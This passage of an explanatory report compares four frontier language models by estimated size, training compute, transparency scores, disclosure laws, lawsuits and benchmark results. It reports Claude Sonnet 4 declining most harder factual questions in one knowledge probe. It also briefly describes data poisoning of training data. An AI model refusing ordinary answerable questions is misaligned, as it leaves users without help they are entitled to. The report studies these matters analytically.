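| GPT-4 Turbo | 55 at most | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |

Erdil then used an internal Epoch model to calculate how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it, assuming $3 per chip per hour. With a profit margin included, a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size best matched GPT-4o's speed and price.

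Erdil's estimate assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a widely repeated number that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 technical report. If that number is wrong, the estimate for GPT-4o could be wrong too. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's hardware, batch sizes and margin, none of which OpenAI has disclosed. The conclusion that GPT-4o is much smaller than GPT-4 is safer than the figure of 200 billion parameters, because a model that is both faster and much cheaper is probably smaller.

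Erdil also guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters. It generated around 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same price, but this is poor evidence that it was the same size, since a company can keep a price steady while its models and costs change. His article appeared in December 2024, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or either Qwen-Max model.

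### Size from memory of famous texts

Two methods from 2026 measure what a model has memorized instead of how it runs. Both assume that a model with more parameters can store more information.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) used 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, which almost every large training dataset should contain many times. Nikolić gave each model passages of 4 to 24 tokens from random places in these texts and asked for the next word. Testing one model took 123,000 prompts.

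Nikolić used the results to estimate a model's size in two ways. The first combines all of the model's scores into one number and converts it into a parameter count, using a curve fitted to 19 dense open-weight models. When Nikolić left out each of these models in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. The second estimate is the size of the largest open model that the closed model clearly beats. Nikolić halves the first estimate to be cautious, then reports the higher of the two figures as a lower bound.

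The bound is 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4. Nikolić left out Google's Pro models because customers cannot turn off the models' reasoning, which could improve the answers without any extra memory. The study did not cover the 2025 Qwen-Max models either.

A mixture-of-experts model may be much larger than the lower bound suggests. Nikolić tested 16 such models of known size, and the bound ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. If GPT-4o is a mixture-of-experts model and its bound is also only 11% of its true size, it has about a trillion parameters.

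The bounds are also less certain than the record of 16 correct results suggests. A method that fails one time in ten would pass 16 tests in a row almost a fifth of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's bound depends on it having beaten a 405-billion-parameter model, and the only two models of that size in the study were Hermes models, which another company had fine-tuned. If they lost some of their recall of the texts during fine-tuning, a smaller model could beat them. The halved estimate from the curve, 286 billion, depends less on this comparison, although the Hermes models also helped determine the top of the curve.

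### Size from recall of rare facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked about obscure facts instead of famous texts. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to have stored the year in which the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the river that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into, and later dropped 89 ambiguous or faulty ones. Among 93 open-weight models, the average score $A$ rose steadily with the total number of parameters $N$, in billions:

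$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + 0.242$$

Inverting the formula gives an estimate of a closed model's size. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%, which gives $\log_{10} N = (0.795 - 0.242)/0.159 = 3.48$, or about 3 trillion parameters. Qwen3-Max scored 68.4%, which gives about 606 billion. Li's 90% prediction interval spans a factor of 3.2 in each direction, or roughly 0.9 to 9.6 trillion for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.2 to 1.9 trillion for Qwen3-Max.

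Alibaba says Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters, so Li's central estimate is at least 40% too low, though its range includes values above a trillion.

Li gives only scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The formula converts GPT-4o's 65.4% into about 390 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4's 51.1% into only 49 billion, far below Nikolić's bound. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate is probably so low because the model often declines to answer, which Li counts as a wrong answer. It refused 85% of the questions at the fifth level of difficulty, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 15% and scored 72.6% on the whole test. Scores therefore depend on caution as well as knowledge. With extended thinking, Sonnet 4's score rises to 57.4%, which would make its estimated size two and a half times as large.

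The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro may be too high because the model almost never refused to answer, even on the hardest questions, and some of its guesses will have been right by luck. Li also chose the questions for the sixth level by keeping those that Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer and a smaller model could not. Li therefore leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the main results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro could also benefit if Google trained it on much of the same text as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Few of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters, so the line is least reliable for the largest models.

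### How much the scoring matters

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-4o has 720 billion parameters and that GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, has 9.7 trillion. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and found two main problems. The first was that Li deducted points for wrong answers but, contrary to the paper's description, stopped the score for each difficulty level from falling below zero. This helped small models, which guess a lot, and so inflated the estimates for large ones. The second was that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had incorrect answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which Sturb and LawrenceC do not regard as reliable either.

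Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" at present. The revised paper removes the deduction for wrong answers and reports ranges. It also shows that several scoring rules fit the open models almost equally well but give estimates for closed models that differ by a factor of two or three. A good fit to the open models therefore doesn't show which rule is right for the closed ones.

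The basic idea held up better, as Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed that newer open models do not answer more questions about these facts correctly than older ones of the same size. Ordinary benchmarks are much less suitable for estimating size, because scores have risen quickly without the models getting larger. According to Li, models of a given size gained about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

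Li also compared the models' wrong answers. Two models trained separately should rarely give the same false founding year, so shared mistakes may indicate a shared origin. Qwen3-Max's wrong answers matched those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B unusually often, but so did those of models from several other companies. Li attributes this to many developers using Llama 3.1 to produce synthetic training data. This is weak evidence about Qwen3-Max, since the comparisons often involve only a few dozen questions, and Sturb and LawrenceC argue that a company's typical style of answering can distort the results.

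### The size estimates compared

All figures are for total parameters. The ranges in the last column use Li's factor of 3.2, and the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 entries in that column were converted from the models' scores.

| Model | Developer | Price and speed (Erdil) | Famous texts (Nikolić) | Rare facts (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 100–400 billion | At least 111 billion | 120 billion–1.2 trillion |
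| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | At least 405 billion | 15–160 billion, lowered by refusals |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | – | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-Max | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | – | – | 0.2–1.9 trillion |

The evidence is best for GPT-4o, where three methods with different weaknesses are all consistent with a size between about 120 and 400 billion parameters. A few hundred billion is therefore a reasonable guess, though GPT-4o could be a larger mixture-of-experts model. Claude Sonnet 4 probably has at least a few hundred billion parameters. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a single method gives a range whose upper end is ten times its lower end.

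Li also tested a model listed only as "qwen-max", which scored 52.8%. It may have been Qwen2.5-Max, but the name alone is not enough to confirm it, so the model is not in the table.

### Training computation

Outsiders have even less evidence for how much computation a developer used in training. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists models that may have taken more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train. When a language model's developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates the figure from benchmark scores. This works only if models with similar scores took similar amounts of computation. Distillation can make that assumption false, because a small model that learns from a larger one can reach a high score with little training of its own.

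Alibaba's token counts for the Qwen-Max models allow a more direct calculation of training compute. A rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. By this rule, pre-training Qwen3-Max took more than $10^{25}$ operations if the model has more than about 46 billion active parameters. If it had exactly a trillion parameters and the same active share as Qwen3-235B-A22B, the total would be $2.0 \times 10^{25}$. With the active share of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, it would be $0.9 \times 10^{25}$. Qwen2.5-Max, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 83 billion active parameters to reach $10^{25}$. The calculation is not possible for the other three models because their developers have published neither active parameter counts nor training token counts.

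### Figures without support

Weights & Biases gave a figure of 325 billion parameters for Qwen2.5-Max, which Alibaba has not confirmed. That size is plausible, and this may be why people repeat it, but many other sizes are just as plausible.

A table of model sizes that circulates online comes from *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu, 2024), a medical paper by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper introduces 3,848 clinical texts for testing whether models can find and correct medical errors. It measured how well models and doctors did this, which does not show the models' parameter counts, and OpenAI has not confirmed a size for GPT-4o. Readers may take the table for inside information because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. The paper came out before Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Qwen-Max models, so it cannot be a source for their sizes.

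Even a careful estimate can change as people pass it on. Thompson, who maintains a public table of AI models, says his figures are the centre of a wide range, so "2T" means roughly 1 to 3 trillion parameters. As an outside check on his figure of 200 billion for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, he cites Erdil's estimate of 200 billion, which was for GPT-4o.

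## What audits, laws and court cases have brought out

Since 2023, a group of university researchers has systematically asked developers how large their models are and what they trained them on, and has published the answers. Governments and courts can go further by ordering companies to disclose information. These efforts have not yet made public a parameter count for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they have revealed some facts about training data and the companies' reasons for keeping the rest private.

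### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large, general models that companies can adapt to many products. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers of such models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computation and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and the company's policies. The indicators measure only disclosure, so a company can earn a point by stating that it gives outside researchers no free API credits.

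Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, wrote their own answers. For the other six, including Anthropic and Alibaba, the researchers collected answers from public documents, with help from an AI agent built on Claude 4. Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 answers, agreeing on 89.4% and settling the other 138 by discussion. Companies could respond to their first scores, and this stage raised the average score by almost 10 points.

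The final average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Much of this fall comes from changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. The list of companies also changed, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5. For the nine companies scored in both years, the published figures imply an average fall of only five or six points. Seven of them scored lower, while IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored higher.

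Some companies disclosed less than before. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025.

The researchers assessed each company's flagship as of May 2025. Google's was Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's was Claude 4, so the results are directly relevant to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For OpenAI they assessed the reasoning model o3 instead of GPT-4o, and for Alibaba the open-weight Qwen 3 models instead of Qwen-Max. The table shows the share of indicators each company satisfied in six areas, and its total score. IBM, the highest scorer, is included for comparison.

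| Area | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Alibaba (Qwen 3) | IBM (Granite 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 100% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Training computation | 0% | 0% | 11% | 11% | 100% |
| Model information | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
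| Monitoring after release | 71% | 57% | 43% | 0% | 100% |
| Total score (out of 100) | 35 | 46 | 41 | 26 | 95 |

One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 points, but 46 is the figure that fits the published average. Anthropic and OpenAI scored the same on 85 of the 100 indicators. Both disclose much more about a model's risks than about how they built it.

### How the researchers scored "basic model properties"

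A company gets the point for this indicator only if it discloses the model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture. The standard for each is fairly low. A size rounded to one significant figure is enough, as is a clear but incomplete description of the architecture.

Google listed the inputs and outputs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and described it as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that produces the index, gives this disclosure no point because it omitted the model's size and components.

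The other three results were:

- Anthropic also got no point. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it disclosed only the input and output types. Anthropic objected that it should receive the point or that the researchers should split the indicator into its parts.
- OpenAI got no point for o3. Its answer was a single sentence about reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* notes that the input and output types were available in its API documentation.
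- Alibaba got the point for Qwen 3. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* lists the size of every model in the series, the number of experts and the main features of the network.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. Google confirmed that its model is a mixture-of-experts model and Anthropic did not, yet both scored zero. GPT-4o would almost certainly have failed this indicator too, since OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. Google also got no point for training hardware, even though it named the chip and the size of each pod, because it left out the total number of chips. The scores are therefore best read together with the written answers.

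### New details in the answers

The answers contain a few facts missing from the developers' main documents. Google used earlier and current Gemini models to generate synthetic data for training and evaluation. This data can include artificial voices and text conversations. Google also pointed to Google-Extended, a setting in a website's robots.txt file that lets the owner keep pages out of the training of future Gemini models.

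Anthropic stated that it develops its Claude models independently and does not derive them from other frontier models.

For Alibaba, the researchers found a privacy policy that lets the company use "de-identified user content" from its Qwen Chat service to improve its AI models. They also found a news report suggesting that Alibaba had licensed data from China Media Group, the state broadcaster. Neither finding shows what went into Qwen2.5-Max or Qwen3-Max, but they are a further reason not to assume that Alibaba trains only on public web pages.

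### Why open weights did not bring Alibaba a high score

Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes Alibaba's 26 points as a poor score "despite releasing open-weight models". Publishing weights earns one point directly and makes a few others easy to earn. For example, Alibaba got the point for a detailed description of the architecture because of a configuration file that anyone can download with the model.

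Most of the index covers things that cannot be learned from a model's weights. Someone who downloads Qwen3-235B-A22B can count its experts, but cannot tell from the weights which websites Alibaba crawled, how much the training cost or how many people use the model. Alibaba also got no points for risks, safety measures in the model, usage data or monitoring after release.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers gathered the answers. Alibaba did not write its own report or respond to its first scores. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as the others, partly because they could reveal previously unpublished information. Language could also have mattered, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search for the two Chinese companies.

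### The developers' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Anthropic also said that naming the companies that license data to it would not necessarily make its development more responsible. Many of OpenAI's answers said only "Not disclosed".

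Google gave more specific reasons. For computation and architecture, it argued that separate figures could be combined to reveal its approach to competitors. The rule of thumb $C \approx 6\,N_{\text{active}}\,D$ shows how this could work. Suppose Google published a training computation of $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations and 100 billion active parameters (invented figures). Anyone could then estimate the number of training tokens:

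$$D \approx \frac{5 \times 10^{25}}{6 \times 10^{11}} \approx 83 \text{ trillion}$$

So Google is right that a few numbers can reveal others. A competitor would learn how Google divided its budget between a larger model and more data, which is useful. It would still lack the data, the filtering methods and the training software.

Google's other main reason is security. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text or images where a developer is likely to collect them, hoping to change how the model behaves. A list of the exact sites and datasets would help the attacker choose a target. This is a good reason to withhold a detailed list of small websites, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. An attacker would probably not benefit from learning that a dataset contains 30 trillion tokens or is 60% English. Google gave no reason for withholding the size of its data or the mix of languages.

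Wan and colleagues also found that Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about how they protect their weights against theft to earn the point for it, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers believe a company can disclose this much detail with little or no loss of security.

IBM's 95 points are the best evidence that disclosure is possible. It received every point for data and computation, and it was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and to let outside organisations access it. IBM even published a budget for Granite 3 8B, which cost about $10 million:

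| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Processing data | $4 million |
| Experiments to choose training settings | $2 million |
| Final pre-training run | $2 million |
| Post-training and its experiments | $2 million |

IBM has less to lose from disclosure, however. Its Granite models are small, and it markets them to businesses as trustworthy, so disclosure helps sell them. Google and Anthropic compete mainly on how capable their models are, and a training method that gives them a few months' lead is worth far more. Writer, which scored 72 while keeping its weights private, also sells to businesses, and its model cost about $7 to $8 million. These two companies show that a developer can answer the questions, but not that a leading laboratory could do so without helping its competitors.

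Wan and colleagues suggest another motive for secrecy, one that Google and Anthropic did not give them. Developers face copyright lawsuits, and a company that names the books or newspapers in its training data gives their owners evidence to use in court. This could explain why data is among the most secretive areas of the index, but it is only an inference.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

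Google released the first experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes both the card and the technical report as significantly delayed. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

Google said at the time that the March version was an experiment and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published a first card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release and two months before the stable version. But it had been selling access to a preview since 4 April, so customers were using the model before they could read about its safety tests. That makes Google's argument less convincing than it would be for a small trial.

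### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models", a category broad enough to include all the models covered here if their developers offer them in the EU. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties for breaking them on 2 August 2026. Most of the information does not become public:

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including architecture, number of parameters, training computation and energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
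| The model's abilities and limits | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| A summary of the training data | Everyone |

The Act requires developers to record many of the figures that outsiders have been trying to estimate, but only regulators can demand to see them.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which encourages them to consider publishing more of this documentation but cannot require it. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the Code, and Alibaba had not. A company that has not signed must still publish the summary of training data. Bommasani, who leads the transparency index, also helped write the Code, so the two projects are not fully independent.

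OpenAI has published training data summaries for at least three models. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, just before penalties became possible. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. Each summary covers the types and quantities of data and applies to the named model and its later releases.

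None of OpenAI's three summaries covers GPT-4o. OpenAI states in each that the model is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier one, so the summaries provide no direct link to GPT-4o's data. OpenAI may well have used some of the same datasets for GPT-4o and these later models, but readers cannot tell which.

Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also Qwen2.5-Max if Alibaba offered it there. The three American developers should all have stopped offering these models themselves by then, so they may never publish summaries for them. The longer deadline does not apply to Qwen3-Max, which came out in September 2025.

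### What California's AB 2013 has produced

California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the state enacted it on 28 September 2024 and required developers to publish their documentation by 1 January 2026. All the information the law requires must be public, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material. A high-level summary is enough, however, and developers can give the number of data points as a general range.

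The law covers systems released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). All four models were released after that date. The law exempts only systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence.

Davis+Gilbert, another law firm, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documentation by the deadline, in varying detail. The firm names these three as examples, so Alibaba may also have published some. The law sets no specific penalty for companies that fail to comply. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California's attorney general shortly before the deadline, arguing that the law was unconstitutional.

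OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, material from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens", which could mean 2 trillion or 50 trillion. This is still slightly more than OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4o, whose system card gives no amount. The summary describes OpenAI's systems in general, so it does not show whether OpenAI trained GPT-4o on every type of data listed.

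PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) also describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as general, with no details of particular datasets. Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their filings on these two, so this lack of detail could become the norm.

Some critics doubt that the companies put much effort into their filings. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that a chatbot wrote Anthropic's filing, citing its formatting and style. This evidence is weak, because people also use headings and bullet points with bold labels. Even if Johnston is right, the filing could still be accurate. The more serious complaint is that the filings do not name the datasets.

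Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that Mark Gray, a copyright lawyer at OpenAI, argued at a December 2025 hearing against requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a model's training data. He pointed to the company's agreements with news organisations such as the Associated Press. Those agreements help only the publishers that have one, so an author without an agreement would still have no simple way to find out whether OpenAI had used a particular book.

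### What lawsuits have put on record

Lawsuits have produced some of the most specific evidence about training data. The clearest example is Bartz v. Anthropic, in which authors sued the company for copying their books.

In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had built its collection of books. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Later it bought millions of printed books, removed their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It used selections from this collection to train language models. Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, meaning US copyright law allowed it without the authors' permission. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not.

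Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

The ruling is much more specific than Anthropic's list of data sources for Claude Sonnet 4, which does not mention books. The list includes "non-public data from third parties", which could cover scanned books, but few readers would guess that. The case does not establish which books, if any, Anthropic used for Sonnet 4. The authors sued in August 2024, nine months before the model came out, so the evidence was mainly about earlier models. Since Anthropic had paid to buy and scan millions of books, it probably used some of them for later models too. The settlement ended the case before a trial, which might have revealed more.

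Authors and news publishers, including the New York Times, have also sued OpenAI. Court filings made public in 2024 showed that in 2022 OpenAI had deleted "books1" and "books2", two collections of books it had used to train GPT-3. Because OpenAI deleted them about two years before it released GPT-4o, they are poor evidence of what GPT-4o was trained on.

The combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026). OpenAI has let the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts search some of its training data on secured computers. They may therefore know whether particular books or articles are in that data, but confidentiality rules bar them from publishing what they found unless it becomes part of the public court record.

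## Benchmark results for the four models

Most public evidence of how well a model works comes from benchmarks, and audits and lawsuits rarely address the question. In 2025 the developers published scores for all four product lines, and a few outside organisations ran some of the same tests. These scores are best read as a record of performance in that year.

### What each test measures

MMMU tests models on college-level questions that come with images. The paper that introduced it, *MMMU*, describes 11,500 questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with images that include charts, maps, sheet music and chemical structures. The score is the share of correct answers. It is an imperfect measure of vision because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, a model can infer or guess many of the answers without the image.

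MMMU-Pro is a harder version of the same test. Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of language models, covers about 1,700 MMMU-Pro questions in its *MMMU Pro* leaderboard. It used the version with four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Video-MME consists of multiple-choice questions about videos. Videos in its "long" category run 30 to 60 minutes. Testers can include or leave out the subtitles, and leaving them out makes the test harder because subtitles can contain an answer that is otherwise only in the picture.

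GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, these are questions that expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts got right. With so few questions, chance matters. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is roughly:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so two models that score 79% and 82% may be equally good.

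SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the changed code must pass two groups of tests, which the model doesn't see. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and the other checks that everything else still works.

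A high score therefore means a model can fix bugs in Python projects that already have good tests. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain describe most of the tasks as simple fixes in familiar projects. Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one project maintainers apply. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed patches from several models, including Claude Opus 4, and would have rejected many that passed the tests.

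LMArena, earlier known as Chatbot Arena, has no answer key. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of models A and B. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, which corresponds to winning about 67% of votes against it. On WebDev Arena, where users compare web applications, its lead was over 500 points, which corresponds to about 95% of votes.

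### The scores

Scores are percentages, and an asterisk marks a figure from the model's own developer. OpenAI's figures date from April 2025, Google's from mid-2025 and Alibaba's from September 2025. Anthropic published its 72.7% score in May 2025, and the other Anthropic figures come from Google's mid-2025 comparison, which uses developers' own numbers. Vals AI's leaderboards are dated 1 September 2026 but do not give dates for individual runs.

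All the GPT-4o results are for the snapshot of 20 November 2024. Google tested the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results marked "exp." are for an experimental version. Epoch AI does not name the version it tested. An empty cell means there is no comparable result.

| Test | Settings | Source | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | One attempt (not stated for GPT-4o) | OpenAI; *Gemini 2.5* | 68.7* | 74.4* | 82.0* | |
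| MMMU-Pro | Four options, one attempt | Vals AI | 62.2 | 72.4; 74.9 with thinking | 81.3 (exp.) | |
| Video-MME | Videos of 30–60 minutes, no subtitles | OpenAI | 65.3* | | | |
| Video-MME | No subtitles | *Gemini 2.5* | | | 84.3* | |
| GPQA Diamond | Developers' own settings | OpenAI; *Gemini 2.5* | 46.0* | 75.4* | 86.4* | |
| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI's own runs | Epoch AI | | | 84.8 | |
| GPQA Diamond | Two prompts per question | Vals AI | 53.8 | 69.4; 75.0 with thinking | 80.8 (exp.) | 79.5 |
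| SWE-bench Verified | One attempt (not stated for GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max) | OpenAI; Anthropic; *Gemini 2.5*; Alibaba Cloud | 33.2* | 72.7* | 59.6* | 69.6* |
| SWE-bench Verified | Several attempts, one chosen | *Gemini 2.5* | | 80.2* | 67.2* | |
| LMArena (text) | Rank, as reported by the developer | *Gemini 2.5* (blog post); Alibaba Cloud | | 	 | 1st (May 2025 preview) | 3rd (September 2025, preview) |

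Qwen3-Max has no image or video results because it accepts only text. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Max, reached seventh place on LMArena in early 2025, and Liu reports that it ranked first for mathematics and coding. These ranks come from different months and different sets of competitors, so they do not show which of the models users preferred.

### Why scores for the same model differ

GPT-4o has two quite different scores on GPQA Diamond, and most of the gap may come from how the answers were extracted. OpenAI got 46% when it searched each response for the answer with a fixed text pattern, and about 54% when it had another model read the responses instead. GPT-4o had evidently answered about 16 more questions correctly, but not in the expected form. Vals AI also used a fixed pattern, but its prompts specified how to phrase the answer, and GPT-4o scored 53.8%.

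Google's comparison table lists a score of 75.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 on GPQA Diamond, without indicating whether the model used extended thinking. The independent results suggest that it did, since the score is very close to Vals AI's result with thinking and six points above the result without it. With thinking, Sonnet 4 used about 8,800 tokens and two minutes per question, compared with 1,900 tokens and 13 seconds without it.

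Epoch AI checked whether developers exaggerate their scores on this test by comparing the claimed scores of eight models, each from a different developer, with its own runs. None of the differences was statistically significant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.6. This makes a large exaggeration unlikely, but the check was too imprecise to detect one of three or four points. Vals AI's lower score for Gemini could reflect the older version, the different prompts or both.

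Independent results can also contain errors. On Vals AI's MMMU-Pro leaderboard, a later Alibaba model called Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, slightly worse than guessing, while its successor scored 84.2%. A technical problem in the test seems more likely than the model being unable to read images at all.

The two Video-MME scores should not be compared directly, because OpenAI's 65.3% for GPT-4o covers only the long videos and Google does not label its 84.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a long-video score. Google's table also gives GPT-4.1 a score of 72.0%, the same figure OpenAI reported for that model on long videos. If Google copied that number, its table may compare scores from different sets of videos. On LVBench, another long-video test, Google reports 78.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.4% for GPT-4.1, so Gemini's lead over OpenAI's models probably doesn't depend on Video-MME alone.

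Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with an audio version of GPT-4o using the same prompts and recordings. On FLEURS, a speech recognition test in 53 languages, Gemini made 6.7 errors per 100 words and GPT-4o Audio Preview made 12.2. GPT-4o Transcribe, a separate OpenAI model built for transcription, made 8.2. All three results come from Google, which had an interest in the outcome.

Models can also rank differently on tests that seem to measure the same skill. Claude Sonnet 4 was 13 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on SWE-bench Verified but 25 points behind on LiveCodeBench (48.9% to 74.2%). LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained programming problems. SWE-bench requires a model to navigate a large existing program, so it is a better guide for choosing a model to maintain software.

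### How the number of attempts changes a score

Claude Sonnet 4 has two SWE-bench scores, 72.7% and 80.2%. The model made one attempt at each task for the lower score. *Gemini 2.5* explains that, for the higher score, the tester could generate several candidate answers and choose one before marking. The extra attempts added 7.5 points, or about 38 of the 500 tasks.

The gain depends both on how often at least one attempt is right and on how often the system then picks a right one:

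$$\text{score} = P(\text{at least one correct}) \times P(\text{picks a correct one} \mid \text{at least one correct})$$

To take invented figures, if at least one attempt were right on 85% of tasks and the system picked a right one on 94% of those tasks, the score would be about 80%. Unlike pass@k, this score also depends on the selection step. A customer can get a similar improvement, but has to pay for every attempt and needs a good way to choose between them.

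Comparing one model's single-attempt score with another's score from several attempts can badly distort the gap between them. Sonnet 4 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.1 points when both get one attempt and by 13.0 when both get several. The lead grows to 20.6 points if only Sonnet gets several attempts, and shrinks to 5.5 if only Gemini does. In the main text of its report, Google uses Gemini's several-attempt score of 67.2% to describe the model's progress, and gives the single-attempt score of 59.6% only in the tables.

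Even the single-attempt scores are not strictly comparable, because each developer used its own scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores for the same models rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits.

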